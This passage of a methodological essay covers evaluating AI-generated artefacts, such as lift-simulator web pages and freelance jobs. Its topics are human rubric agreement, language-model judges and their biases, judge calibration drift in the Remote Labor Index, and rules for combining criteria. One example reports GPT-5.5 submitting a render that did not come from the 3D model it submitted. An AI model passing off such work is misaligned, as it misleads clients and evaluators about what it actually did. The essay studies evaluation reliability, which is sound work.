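| Two annotators, human-written rubrics | 50 | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Model-written against human-written rubrics | 50 | 90.0% | 96.9% |
| Two annotators, model-written rubrics | 654 | 89.7% | 94.0% |

The samples with and without a rubric differ in size and may differ in difficulty, so this is not a controlled comparison. But if both samples are random, the gap of 27 percentage points is more than four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

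Most of the improvement involves ties. Without a rubric, the annotators disagreed on 35 of the 100 pairs. If the last column leaves out every pair that either annotator called a tie, they chose opposite winners in at most ten of those 35, and in at least 25 one annotator called a tie while the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they usually picked the same one even without the rubric, so the rubric seems to have helped them mainly to decide how big a difference has to be before it counts.

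These percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement, but chance alone doesn't explain them. If both annotators gave each of the three verdicts as often as it appears in the final labels, they would agree by chance on about 36% of pairs. An agreement of 89.7% would then give a kappa of about 0.84.

The annotators were two of the paper's authors, and they followed written guidelines as well as the rubric trees. Under these guidelines, working functions generally mattered more than looks, looks decided between two apps that both worked well, and annotators were not supposed to call a tie if they could see an important difference. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the guidelines, or from two colleagues learning each other's standards, and outsiders with the same rubric might agree less.

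### Whether a rubric creates agreement by leaving things out

Raters told to prefer the app with more buttons would agree perfectly, but their choices would reveal almost nothing about quality. A critic could say that the guidelines in WebDevJudge had a similar but weaker effect. Suppose two annotators compare model A's glass tower, with its faulty lift, to model B's plain but working shaft. Without guidelines, one might choose the tower and the other the shaft. If the guidelines put function first, both would choose the shaft, and the data would not show that they still disagree about the tower.

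A defender of rubrics could reply that every criterion requires raters to ignore something. Someone grading correctness is supposed to ignore the tower's beauty, and mixing the two would make the grades worse, not more honest. The results on ties also suggest that the rubric wasn't mainly making raters switch winners, since they rarely chose opposite winners without it.

The reply works for a single criterion, where the definition determines what is irrelevant, but it is weaker for an overall verdict. "Function before looks" is a reasonable priority, but the original users may not have shared it. Labels made under this rule are good evidence of which app an engineer who puts function first would choose, but weaker evidence of which app the public would prefer.

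An evaluator could test whether a rubric removes noise or something people care about. One group would judge pairs of apps with the rubric, a second would judge them without it, and a large third group would use the apps and vote freely. If the verdicts made with the rubric predict the third group's votes better than the verdicts made without it, the rubric has mostly removed noise. If they predict the votes worse, the rubric has made raters agree more about something that matters less to users. Li and colleagues compare users' votes only with verdicts made without a rubric, so we can't tell from their figures which effect a rubric has.

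### Disagreement as error and as information

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish treat disagreement mainly as error. On this view, each summary has a true quality, raters measure it imperfectly, and a statistical model should remove as much of the raters' influence as possible. The opposite view is that disagreement contains information about the raters or the work, which a single corrected score discards. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* takes this second view of annotators who label texts for racism. It groups annotators with similar perspectives and scores each text separately for each group, so that no group's view is lost in a consensus.

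Treating disagreement as error penalises unusual taste, because a model built on a single ranking of quality will class someone who consistently prefers neon pages as unreliable. Treating disagreement as information risks finding perspectives in noise, since a program can divide even random grades into groups. An evaluator should report that a panel has two schools of taste only if the groups reappear when the same people grade again or grade new pages.

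Whether to treat disagreement as error or as information should depend on its cause. When the aim is to compare artefacts, severity and inconsistency are errors, so it makes sense to adjust for severity and average out inconsistency. If raters interpret the rubric differently, the evaluator should rewrite the unclear part and have people grade again, because averaging would combine answers to different questions. Lasting differences in taste are information about the audience, so the evaluator should report the spread.

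When raters disagree about correctness, there is usually a fact to discover and at most one side can be right, but that side is sometimes the minority. Suppose four raters give a lift simulator a 5, and a fifth gives it a 2 after pressing two call buttons at once and making the car stop permanently. The average is 4.4, a majority vote gives 5, and a Rasch model may flag the fifth rater as unusual. All three methods treat the most careful rater as the source of the error. The evaluator should instead ask the fifth rater what happened, press the same two buttons, and correct the other four grades if the car stops.

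## Language models as graders

If people grade 1,000 lift simulators on three criteria, with six grades per criterion, they must make 18,000 judgements, which few evaluators can afford. A language model can make that many quickly and cheaply, but averaging its repeated grades does not remove the mistakes it makes every time.

### Setting up a judge

An evaluator first decides what evidence the judge gets, such as code, screenshots, a video or a browser in which to use the page. WebDevJudge showed that judges reading code and agents operating pages miss different faults. In *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), eleven models designed app screens in Figma, a professional design program, from 84 written specifications. The judges received both screenshots and the structure of each design file, including the layer names that other designers rely on when they edit it. GPT-6 Astra scored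 85.7% overall, one point behind Claude Opus 5.5. Screenshots alone would not have shown its weakness in file organisation, where it scored 69.9% and Opus scored 86.4%.

The judge can then grade all the criteria in one request or use a separate request for each. A joint prompt briefly describes aesthetics, correctness and complexity, and asks for a whole number from 1 to 5 for each, on its own line. Separate requests reduced halo effects for most judges in Sunkavalli's essay audit, but the judge has to reread the page each time. Based on the costs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, separate requests were about 1.2 to 1.8 times as expensive as joint ones for three judge models.

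Finally, the evaluator has to turn the judge's output into a score, most simply by using the number the judge writes. Huang and colleagues added up points on 22 rubric items, for a maximum of 53, and averaged the totals over three judges with three passes each.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested a finer method for judges whose internal probabilities are accessible. Before a judge writes a grade, it assigns a probability pᵢ to each possible grade i. The score is the weighted average

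S = Σ i × pᵢ

Suppose a judge gives one lift simulator probabilities of 0.1 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5, so its weighted average score is 4.2. Another gets 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so its score is 3.8. Both would get a 4 if only the most likely grade were used. In tests on pairs of responses, methods based on these probabilities picked the better response up to 5 percentage points more often than grades out of ten did, though they failed for one judge that could not follow the prompt.

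### Agreement, ranking and level

A judge can pass or fail each of three tests: agreeing with people about individual artefacts, ranking models in the same order as people do, and getting the absolute level right (the average grade or the share of artefacts that are good enough).

A judge that passes one test may fail another. Suppose people and a judge each decide whether to accept 100 lift simulators from model A and 100 from model C. The judge wrongly accepts ten of model A's simulators and wrongly rejects ten of model C's.

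| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 |
| C | 55 | 45 |
| Total | 105 | 105 |

The judge agrees with people on 90% of pages and gets the overall level exactly right, but it puts the wrong model first.

On single artefacts, recent judges agree with people moderately well. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), which tests models on several kinds of media, the judge matched human verdicts on correctness 70.8% of the time, ranging from 66.5% for images to 74.4% for video. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.41. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used models to judge interface screenshots. Their kappa with the majority of human votes was 0.48 for GPT-5.4 and 0.591 for the newer GPT-5.5, compared with an average of 0.724 between human experts. GPT-5.4 also approved 43% of the cases that people rejected.

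*AUV-Bench* (2026) found that leading models agreed moderately with professional designers about how good an interface looked, but were much worse at identifying which design principles it broke. An evaluator who wants a separate grade for each aspect of aesthetics therefore needs to check the model's grades on each one.

Language models tend to be more reliable at ranking models than at judging single artefacts, because their errors on single artefacts partly cancel out. In FigmaEval, the judges' scores agreed with professional designers' choices on 76.6% of pairs of designs, and the two resulting rankings of models had a Kendall's tau of 0.764. By the published scores, the rankings put 48 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order and six in the opposite order, and one pair was tied in only one ranking. All seven mismatches were among five models in the middle, which the designers also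 hardly separated, as each won between 46.8% and 49.5% of its human comparisons.

The absolute level of a grade is harder to get right, and models can err in either direction. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, people gave a set of essays by English learners a 4 or 5 in 36.3% of cases, but none of the three judge models did so in more than 4.2%. GPT-5.4, however, graded interfaces too generously. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) similarly found that the accuracy of judges' probabilities varied between subject areas independently of how well the judges ranked responses.

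An evaluator can sometimes correct the level of a judge's grades by comparing them with a trusted rater's and then shifting or stretching them. *Who Drifted* (2026) fitted such corrections for a cheap judge on 600 items, using a stronger judge as the trusted rater, and tested them on another 600. The corrections removed the average error on every criterion. But the cheap judge's verbosity grades had almost no relation to the stronger judge's, and shifting or stretching them could not change that.

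### The Remote Labor Index

The most striking failure of this kind of correction comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs. AI agents attempt real freelance jobs, such as redesigning a ring or animating an advert, and people compare each result with a paid professional's work on the same job. The automation rate is the share of jobs on which the AI's work is judged at least as good.

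Human grading became more expensive as models improved, so in July 2026 the Center reported on an automated judge. The judge was an agent that opened both pieces of work in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center calibrated it on four older systems: Manus 1.6 Max, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. People had accepted 3.3% of these systems' combined work, and the Center set a single threshold so that the judge accepted about the same share. It then used that threshold for two newer models.

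| Model | People | Automated judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older systems combined | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

The judge still ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and put both new models far above the older ones. But it gave GPT-5.5 a higher rate than the 15.8% that people gave Fable 5, the best model on the benchmark. Mixing the judge's figures with human ones would therefore have put GPT-5.5 ahead of Fable 5, which completed more than twice as many jobs.

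The judge also became more lenient towards bad work. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%, so at least 11.65% of the jobs were false acceptances. That is at least 12.4% of the work that people rejected. For the older systems, this rate was at most about 3.4%, assuming every acceptance was a mistake. The rate therefore more than tripled, so nobody could have relied on a threshold set on older work.

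The Center's explanation is that grading these jobs is itself difficult computer work. A judge has to open each file in the right professional program, use it competently and assess the result as a client would. Agents are still weak at this, so the judge has many of the same limitations as the models it grades. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive bathroom render that did not come from the 3D model it submitted. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry, which it won't do if it can't reliably use the software.

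The judge's lack of skill with the software explains why it misses faults, but doesn't fully explain why it overrated only the newer models, since it was presumably just as unskilled when it graded the older ones. The older models' failures were probably easier to see. A judge can reject a missing file or a garbled picture without any skill in 3D design, but it needs that skill to find faults when the picture looks good.

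The Center also added a critic agent when it ran the newer models, which may have contributed. The critic opened files, took screenshots and sent work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. If the critic and the judge miss the same faults, this process would remove only the faults that the judge can detect. The Center does not report testing this.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) found the same pattern in programming, where tests can show whether a solution works. Three judge models graded solutions to 250 software problems from eight versions of a coding agent. The more capable the version, the more often the judges accepted its failed solutions (average rank correlation 0.944), which suggests that better models make mistakes that are harder to notice.

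The Center concludes that its automated judge is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people for measuring absolute capability. It also cites OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, whose automated grader agrees with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agree with each other.

### Order effects

Judges' grades also depend on features of the prompt unrelated to the artefact, such as the order of the criteria. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six openly available models grade 96 stories on six criteria and 400 news summaries on four, listing the criteria in different orders. A criterion's position in the list significantly affected its grade in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The largest shift in an average grade was 0.80 on a five-point scale.

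If every lift simulator is graded with the same prompt, a bias that shifts all the grades equally doesn't change the ranking, but one that varies between simulators can. Xu and colleagues tested this with a related bias, which comes from the order in which the prompt lists the possible grades. When grading stories, Gemma-3-27B chose the last grade in the list 29.3% of the time and the first 13.9%, although every grade appeared equally often in each position. For prompts with four competing responses, Xu and colleagues compared rankings from one fixed order with rankings averaged over ten orders. The top response changed for 15% to 41% of these prompts, though many of those responses may have been close in quality.

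Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect on the bias. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. Averaging over different orders worked better. Using three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with people that using ten gave. Running the same order ten times gave only 8% of that improvement, because a judge at temperature 0 gives nearly the same answer each time. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. The six judges were small or medium-sized models, so the size of the bias in leading models is uncertain.

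### Unstable and compressed scores

Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judge models grade responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges gave a response its most common grade 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent only 40% to 50%. Scores also clustered near the top of the scale. Each prompt had a preferred and a rejected response, and some of the strongest judges gave even the rejected ones averages between 7 and 8 out of 10. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look good when a judge sees them on their own.

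When a judge's grades cluster in a narrow range, different responses can receive the same grade. The table shows how often one judge, Llama 70B, graded the preferred response higher than, equal to or lower than the other response on each of two scales.

| Scale | Higher | Equal | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

The longer scale turned some ties into correct choices and others into mistakes. When the judge gave two responses different scores, it was right 87% of the time on the shorter scale and 84% on the longer one. GPT-4 chose the "preferred" responses, so these figures measure agreement with another model, not with people.

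### Reliability by criterion and scale length

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, measured how consistently seven models judged different criteria. They gave each judge four versions of the same prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They then treated each version like a separate rater in the equation

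P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(θ − βₖ)])

Here θ is the artefact's quality, and βₖ is the quality at which the probability of a grade of k or higher is one half. α is how sharply the prompt separates good work from bad. For a page with a quality of 1 and a β₄ of 0.5, the probability of a grade of 4 or higher is 0.73 if α is 2, but only 0.56 if α is 0.5.

Reliability varied greatly by criterion. For chatbot replies, it was only 0.34 to 0.53 on the yes/no question of whether a reply was understandable, perhaps because nearly all the replies were. Three other criteria used three grades in the original scheme, and Choi and colleagues also tried five and seven grades. The table gives the range across the seven judges.

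| Criterion | 3 grades | 5 grades | 7 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.57–0.87 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.81–0.95 |
| Coherence | 0.79–0.86 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.87–0.97 |
| Engagingness | 0.70–0.87 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.92–0.96 |

A scale with five grades worked better than one with three, but seven grades were not consistently better than five. More detailed instructions made the judges less sensitive to small changes in wording, but had little effect on reliability.

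These figures measure only how consistent each judge is with itself. On generated and edited images, reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but the judges' grades had almost no correlation with people's, so they were apparently measuring something other than what people meant by quality. For text, the correlations were 0.2 to 0.5. The image judges included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the FigmaEval results suggest that newer models are better at visual work.

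### Decision models

A decision model is a cheaper grader that returns a probability for each permitted answer, without an explanation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared the decision models Jev and Perplexity's Decider with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in September and October 2026. All five graded the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, taken from seven benchmarks with human grades.

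Jev graded everything for about six cents. Depending on the set-up, the judge models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. Yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most six of 27 comparisons, partly because all the graders did poorly on some material. On one set of chatbot answers, a rule that always gave the same grades was right 60% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three judge models.

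Using a decision model first and passing uncertain cases to a judge model saved money but added at most 2.7 percentage points to the accuracy of the best single grader. Although the two kinds of grader work differently, they made the same mistakes. When Jev was confidently wrong about a graded scale, the judge models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Agreement between different automated graders is therefore weak evidence that they are right. None of the material was a web page or a design, so the results may not hold for visual artefacts.

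### Autograders and non-experts

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares how closely a judge model, or "autograder", matches expert grades under five ways of using a rubric. The graded material was school essays, biology answers, records of agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. Putting the whole rubric in one prompt generally worked best. Splitting the rubric for harmful requests into weighted sub-criteria raised GPT-4.1's average error from 9.8% to 23.5% of the scale. The researchers had tuned the weights on artificial examples, which may have caused some of the increase, so the result doesn't show that all detailed rubrics make grading worse.

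Dev and colleagues also recruited three non-experts to grade the essays and three to grade the biology answers. On the essays, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than the non-experts' average of 16%, and the difference was statistically significant. On biology, the gap was 5.3 points in a simple comparison, but it fell to 1.5 points and was no longer significant after adjusting for differences between graders. These comparisons depend heavily on which three people did the grading. Dev and colleagues call this a small, preliminary pilot, and estimate that the autograder cost less than a thousandth as much. Their results support replacing untrained graders on similar written work more than replacing experts.

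### Judges that favour their own work

Models often grade outputs that they or closely related models produced. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges' assessments with human labels on separate criteria and found self-preference for most combinations of judge and criterion.

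Models can favour their own outputs even when the grading criteria are precise. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on yes/no items that a program could check. On programming tasks, GPT-5 judged 97% of items correctly, but it was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass one of its own failures as one from an unrelated model. On medical conversations, where people had written the rubrics, self-preference changed some models' scores by as much as 10 points.

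Judges showed much more self-preference when they compared two responses directly than when they checked rubric items. Showing them one item at a time reduces halo effects, but it led to slightly more self-preference than showing them all the items at once. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), however, reports no detectable preference for a judge's own model in data from earlier experiments on "AI–AI bias". It instead describes a preference for model-written text shared across models. If so, choosing a judge from another company would help in comparisons between models but not in comparisons with a human reference.

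In FigmaEval, two of the three judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were among the models being graded. Human designers also put Opus 5.5 first, so self-preference can't be the only reason it won. But it led GPT-6 Astra by only one point in the three judges' scores, and a modest bias in one judge could account for much of that lead.

### Validating a judge and rechecking it

Suppose an evaluator has tested a judge on an old model's lift simulators and found that it accepts a share T of the good pages and a share F of the bad ones. A standard formula corrects its acceptance rate:

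corrected rate = (judged rate − F) / (T − F)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good pages (T = 0.9) and 20% of the old model's bad pages (F = 0.2). If half the old model's pages are good, the judge accepts 55% of its pages overall, and the formula correctly gives (0.55 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.5. Half of a new model's pages are also good, but its bad pages look better, so the judge accepts 34% of those. The judge therefore accepts 62% of the new model's pages overall, and the formula, still using F = 0.2, gives 60%. The correction increases the apparent improvement from 7 percentage points to 10, although the true improvement is zero.

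Li shows that this happens because the correction divides any change in the judge's errors by T − F, which is less than 1, and so makes that part of the mistake larger. In tests on successive versions of a coding agent, reusing the old version's correction raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points, partly because the estimates of T and F were noisy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also found that reusing a correction distorts comparisons between models more than it distorts estimates for a single model.

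An evaluator could therefore validate a judge for lift simulators as follows.

1. Collect pages from every model in the comparison, including the newest, and have at least two people grade each one by using it. Include a few deliberate traps, such as a beautiful page whose lift doesn't work.
2. Run the judge with the exact prompt and evidence planned for the real grading. For each criterion, compare its agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, then check the ranking and the level separately.
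3. Count the bad pages it accepts and the good pages it rejects for each model. A judge with the same error rates for all models is safer than one with fewer errors that favour one of them.
4. Change the order of the criteria, restyle some pages and repeat some gradings. Average over several orders if the grades move.
5. Publish only what the judge has passed. If it ranks models correctly but gets the level wrong, report the ranking and leave absolute claims to people.
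6. If the judge model changes, regrade the original pages to see whether its grades have moved. If a new contestant appears, have people grade its pages and its predecessor's for the same prompts, because the old pages can't reveal errors that only the new ones provoke.

The last step needs a reasonable number of human grades, and using the judge reduces that number only slightly. Li found that, with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the uncertainty in a comparison by only 5%. An evaluator would need about 100 bad pages from each model to detect a rise in the false acceptance rate from 3.4% to 12.4%, like the one in the Remote Labor Index. With that many pages, the difference would be about two and a half standard errors.

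## Combining several criteria into one score

To give each page one score, an evaluator needs a rule for combining the raters' grades on each criterion. The choice of rule determines which of the three lift simulators scores highest.

### Five rules

A weighted sum multiplies each grade by a weight and adds the results. The weights total 1, so equal weights give the plain average. The geometric mean multiplies the grades together and, for three criteria, takes the cube root. The lowest-grade rule scores a page by its worst grade. A gate removes any page that falls below a minimum grade on one criterion, and another rule then ranks the rest. Under strict priority, the evaluator ranks pages on the most important criterion and uses the others, in order of importance, only to break ties.

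| Rule | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.00 | 3.33 | 3.67 | A |
| Weighted sum, 0.6 on correctness and 0.2 on each other criterion | 3.20 | 4.00 | 3.80 | B |
| Geometric mean | 3.68 | 3.11 | 3.63 | A |
| Lowest grade | 2 | 2 | 3 | C |
| Gate of 3 on correctness, then plain average | Out | 3.33 | 3.67 | C |
| Strict priority, correctness first | Third | First | Second | B |

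Small changes in the weights can therefore put any of the three models first, even with the same nine grades and without reversing the complexity scale. Suppose correctness has weight w and the other two criteria share the rest equally. Model A wins if w is below 0.43, model C wins between 0.43 and 0.5, and model B wins above 0.5. Two evaluators who chose 0.42 and 0.51 would probably describe their priorities similarly, but the first would pick model A's glass tower and the second would pick model B's grey shaft.

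The rules differ in how far a high grade can make up for a low one. A weighted sum allows full compensation, since a point gained on one criterion always offsets a fixed loss on another. The geometric mean also allows compensation, but it penalises uneven work. *VAHBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that produce short drama series, compares scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 with scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05. Both sets average 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.60 and 0.34. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) treats a large gap between the two means as useful information, because it shows that a good average depends on strong scores making up for a weak one.

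The geometric mean depends on where the scale starts. If the evaluator renumbers the five grades from 0 to 4, the geometric means become 2.52 for A, 2.00 for B and 2.62 for C, so model C overtakes model A. Renumbering the grades this way never changes the order under a plain average. A single 0 also makes the geometric mean 0, so evaluators usually replace zeros with a small minimum value, whose size affects the result. For scores of 1, 1 and 0, the minimum of 0.05 in VAHBench gives a geometric mean of 0.37, while the minimum of one billionth in the Token Efficiency Index gives 0.001.

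Under the lowest-grade rule, an improvement counts only if it raises the worst grade. A 2 on one criterion also counts the same as a 2 on any other, so models A and B tie, although A got its 2 for ignoring calls and B got its 2 for being simple.

With a gate, one point can greatly change a model's rank. If another rater gave model A a 3 for correctness, its average would be 4.33 and it would go from disqualified to first. Strict priority has a similar problem, because even the smallest lead on the first criterion outweighs any lead on the others. If scores have decimals, ties are rare, so the later criteria hardly ever count.

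Zhang and colleagues use a gradual version of a gate. Their total is

S = 100 × C × Q^(3/4) × P^(1/4)

where C is completeness (roughly, how much of the requested footage the agent delivered without padding), Q is basic quality, and P is how reliably the agent worked and how honestly it reported the results. All three run up to 1, so the total can never exceed 100 × C. If completeness is 0.1 and the rest of the formula comes to 0.8, the total is 8.0. A plain average of the two would give 45.0 and a geometric mean 28.3, which is generous for a series that is mostly missing.

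But the total then reflects little except completeness. In 180 runs, its rank correlation with completeness was 0.956, while completeness and quality were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

### What a weighted sum assumes

Suppose a fourth model, D, builds a beautiful glass tower, but an error in its script stops the lift cars from ever moving. Raters give it 5 for aesthetics, 1 for correctness and, after reading the code, 5 for complexity. Its plain average is 3.67, which equals model C's and is higher than model B's, even though model B's lift works.

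Averaging raw grades treats every step on a scale as worth the same. On the correctness scale, going from 1 to 2 can turn a page that doesn't work into one that completes most trips, while going from 4 to 5 only removes an occasional detour. An evaluator can fix this by converting grades to points before averaging them. For example, the five correctness grades could be worth 0, 50, 75, 95 and 100 points, with even steps from 0 to 100 on the other two criteria. But model D would still average 66.7 points and model B 58.3, so unequal steps are only part of the problem.

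Another condition for using a weighted sum is mutual preferential independence. With three criteria, this means that the trade-off between any two must not depend on the third. Smith and Dyer (2021) describe this condition in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, drawing partly on Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives.

A weighted sum can't represent a preference between looks and features that depends on correctness. Suppose a teacher has to choose between a plain simulator with many features and a beautiful one with few. If both work, the teacher prefers the one with more features. If neither runs, the teacher prefers the beautiful one, because a picture of it can still go on a slide. Whatever the weights or points, a weighted sum ranks the two simulators the same way in both cases, because they are equally correct and their correctness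 points cancel out.

The usual method of setting points one criterion at a time also requires difference independence, which means that an improvement on one criterion is worth the same whatever the other grades are. The page grades don't meet this condition, because raising a page's looks from 3 to 5 is worth something if the lift works but almost nothing on model D's page.

Smith and Dyer describe someone who values a life by multiplying a measure of health, the square root of its length in years, and a value for consumption. This person meets the first condition but not the second, since better health is worth more in a longer life. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a correct weighted sum exists. But if an analyst asks for the point halfway between a health of 0.2 and a health of 1.0, the person would naturally answer 0.6, while the correct sum uses 0.45. An analyst who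 adds up the natural answers can rank lives in the wrong order.

Someone who values looks only to the extent that a page works should likewise multiply the two scores or put a gate on correctness. A weighted sum is easier to defend for pages that already work, because better looks may be worth about the same on each. Some benchmarks in effect apply a gate first and then add. According to *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (2026), the official scoring of the benchmark Vision2Web gives a website zero on everything, including its looks, if it fails to start within ten minutes. For interactive sites, it then averages the visual and functional scores. Model D's page would pass that gate because it loads, so a gate for lift simulators would have to check that the lift moves.

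### Nominal and effective weights

The weights in a formula, such as 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for aesthetics, are nominal weights. A criterion's effective weight, its actual influence on the ranking, also depends on how much its grades vary.

| Model | Correctness | Aesthetics | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.15 |
| Y | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.92 |
| Z | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.69 |

The ranking follows the aesthetics scores, even though aesthetics has the lower weight. Model X gains 0.60 over model Z on aesthetics (0.3 × 2.0) and loses only 0.14 on correctness (0.7 × 0.2).

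Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If publications have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1, and none of them are correlated, publications account for 78% of the variation in the total and the others for 11% each. (The paper gives 1.6% for each of the others, but the three shares must add up to 100%.)

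Criteria with equal variances can still have unequal influence on the total if some of them are correlated. With a correlation of 0.7 between teaching and administration, each of those two has a squared correlation of 0.66 with the total, compared with 0.23 for publications. Similarly, aesthetics and complexity put the three lift simulator pages in the same order, so the plain average counted that order twice and the order for correctness once.

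Paruolo and colleagues found mismatches between the criteria's weights and their actual influence in well-known rankings. In the 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the teacher-student ratio had a nominal weight of 20% but only about 9% of the influence. The four indicators in the 2009 Human Development Index had weights from 11% to 33%, yet all were about equally influential.

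A mismatch between a criterion's weight and its influence on the ranking can be acceptable, because a weight can also be an exchange rate between criteria. In the table, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 mean that one point of correctness makes up for 2.33 points of aesthetics, however much the grades vary. If all the models are about equally correct, aesthetics can reasonably decide their ranking, but the evaluator shouldn't then tell readers that correctness accounts for 70% of it.

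Evaluators often standardise the grades, as WebCraftBench does, by subtracting each criterion's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With the same weights, the three models then score −0.4, 0 and 0.4, so model Z ranks first. A tenth of a point in correctness now counts for more than a whole point in aesthetics, even if the tenth is noise. The result also depends on which other models are compared. Adding a fourth model with 1.0 for correctness and 3.5 for aesthetics widens the spread in correctness and puts model X first again, although the grades of X, Y and Z are unchanged.

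Judge models can also create unequal influence when they give a continuous score for how confident they are that an output meets a criterion. Suppose a judge's score for door safety averages 10 points higher for pages that pass than for pages that fail, while the gap for the floor display is 2 points. With equal weights, passing on door safety adds on average five times as much to the total as passing on the floor display. A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by this gap, as Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*.

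Fan and colleagues tried using the correct labels to make the gaps equal. For one judge's raw scores, the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. This was partly because dividing by a small gap also enlarges the errors in that criterion's scores. Equal influence is therefore not worthwhile if it gives more weight to the criteria the judge grades worst.

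### VisualArtifactSpec

The benchmark *VisualArtifactSpec 1.0* (Ouyang, Tang and colleagues, November 2026) combines several of these rules. It tested nine AI agents on 211 tasks, which called for presentations, static graphics, animations and videos, and websites.

An output can earn up to 50 points for meeting the stated requirements. Each group of checks covers one objective, such as citing sources or supporting a required operation, and the 50 points are split equally among the groups. The output earns a group's points only if it passes every check in that group. With ten groups, an output loses five points for each group in which it fails one or more checks.

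A judge model then rates 18 quality criteria from −3 to +3. A 0 means ordinary work without real defects and earns no points, while +1 earns 10, +2 earns 25 and +3 earns 50. A weighted average of these points raises or lowers the total by up to 50. Visuals make up 50% of the average, content 25%, organisation 15%, and delivery (such as whether the files open and people can edit them) 10%. Ordinary work that meets every requirement therefore scores 50, and the full range is −50 to 100. A website that can't run because of its own faults fails every check and gets −3 on every criterion.

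GPT-6 Astra came first with 70.52, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 69.37 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 65.03. Claude Sonnet 5 came last with 42.12. The table breaks down the gap between first and last. It shows the four quality scores before weighting, with the weights applied in the last column.

| Part | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 49.51 | 41.96 | 7.6 |
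| Visuals | 20.14 | −1.29 | 10.7 |
| Content | 21.61 | −0.08 | 5.4 |
| Organisation | 22.75 | 3.32 | 2.9 |
| Delivery | 21.22 | 3.27 | 1.8 |

Quality made up 73.4% of the gap. Visuals alone contributed more than the requirements, although each can change a total by the same 50 points. Most agents met nearly all the requirements, so their scores on that half of the scheme differed little.

Ouyang and colleagues also recalculated the scores from the same judge verdicts under three other rules. One used equal steps between ratings, another weighted the four quality dimensions equally, and the third gave credit for each passed check instead of each passed group. The eight agents with scores under all three rules stayed in the same order. Quality's 73.4% share of the gap is less stable. Calculated from the published totals, it would be 79% with equal steps, 73% with equal weights and 82% with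 credit for each check.

All three alternatives are still sums, so they don't show what a geometric mean or a gate on the whole artefact would do. But other rules might not have changed the ranking much. In 32 of the 36 pairs of agents, one agent has the higher average on all five parts in the table, and any rule that rewards higher averages would put it ahead.

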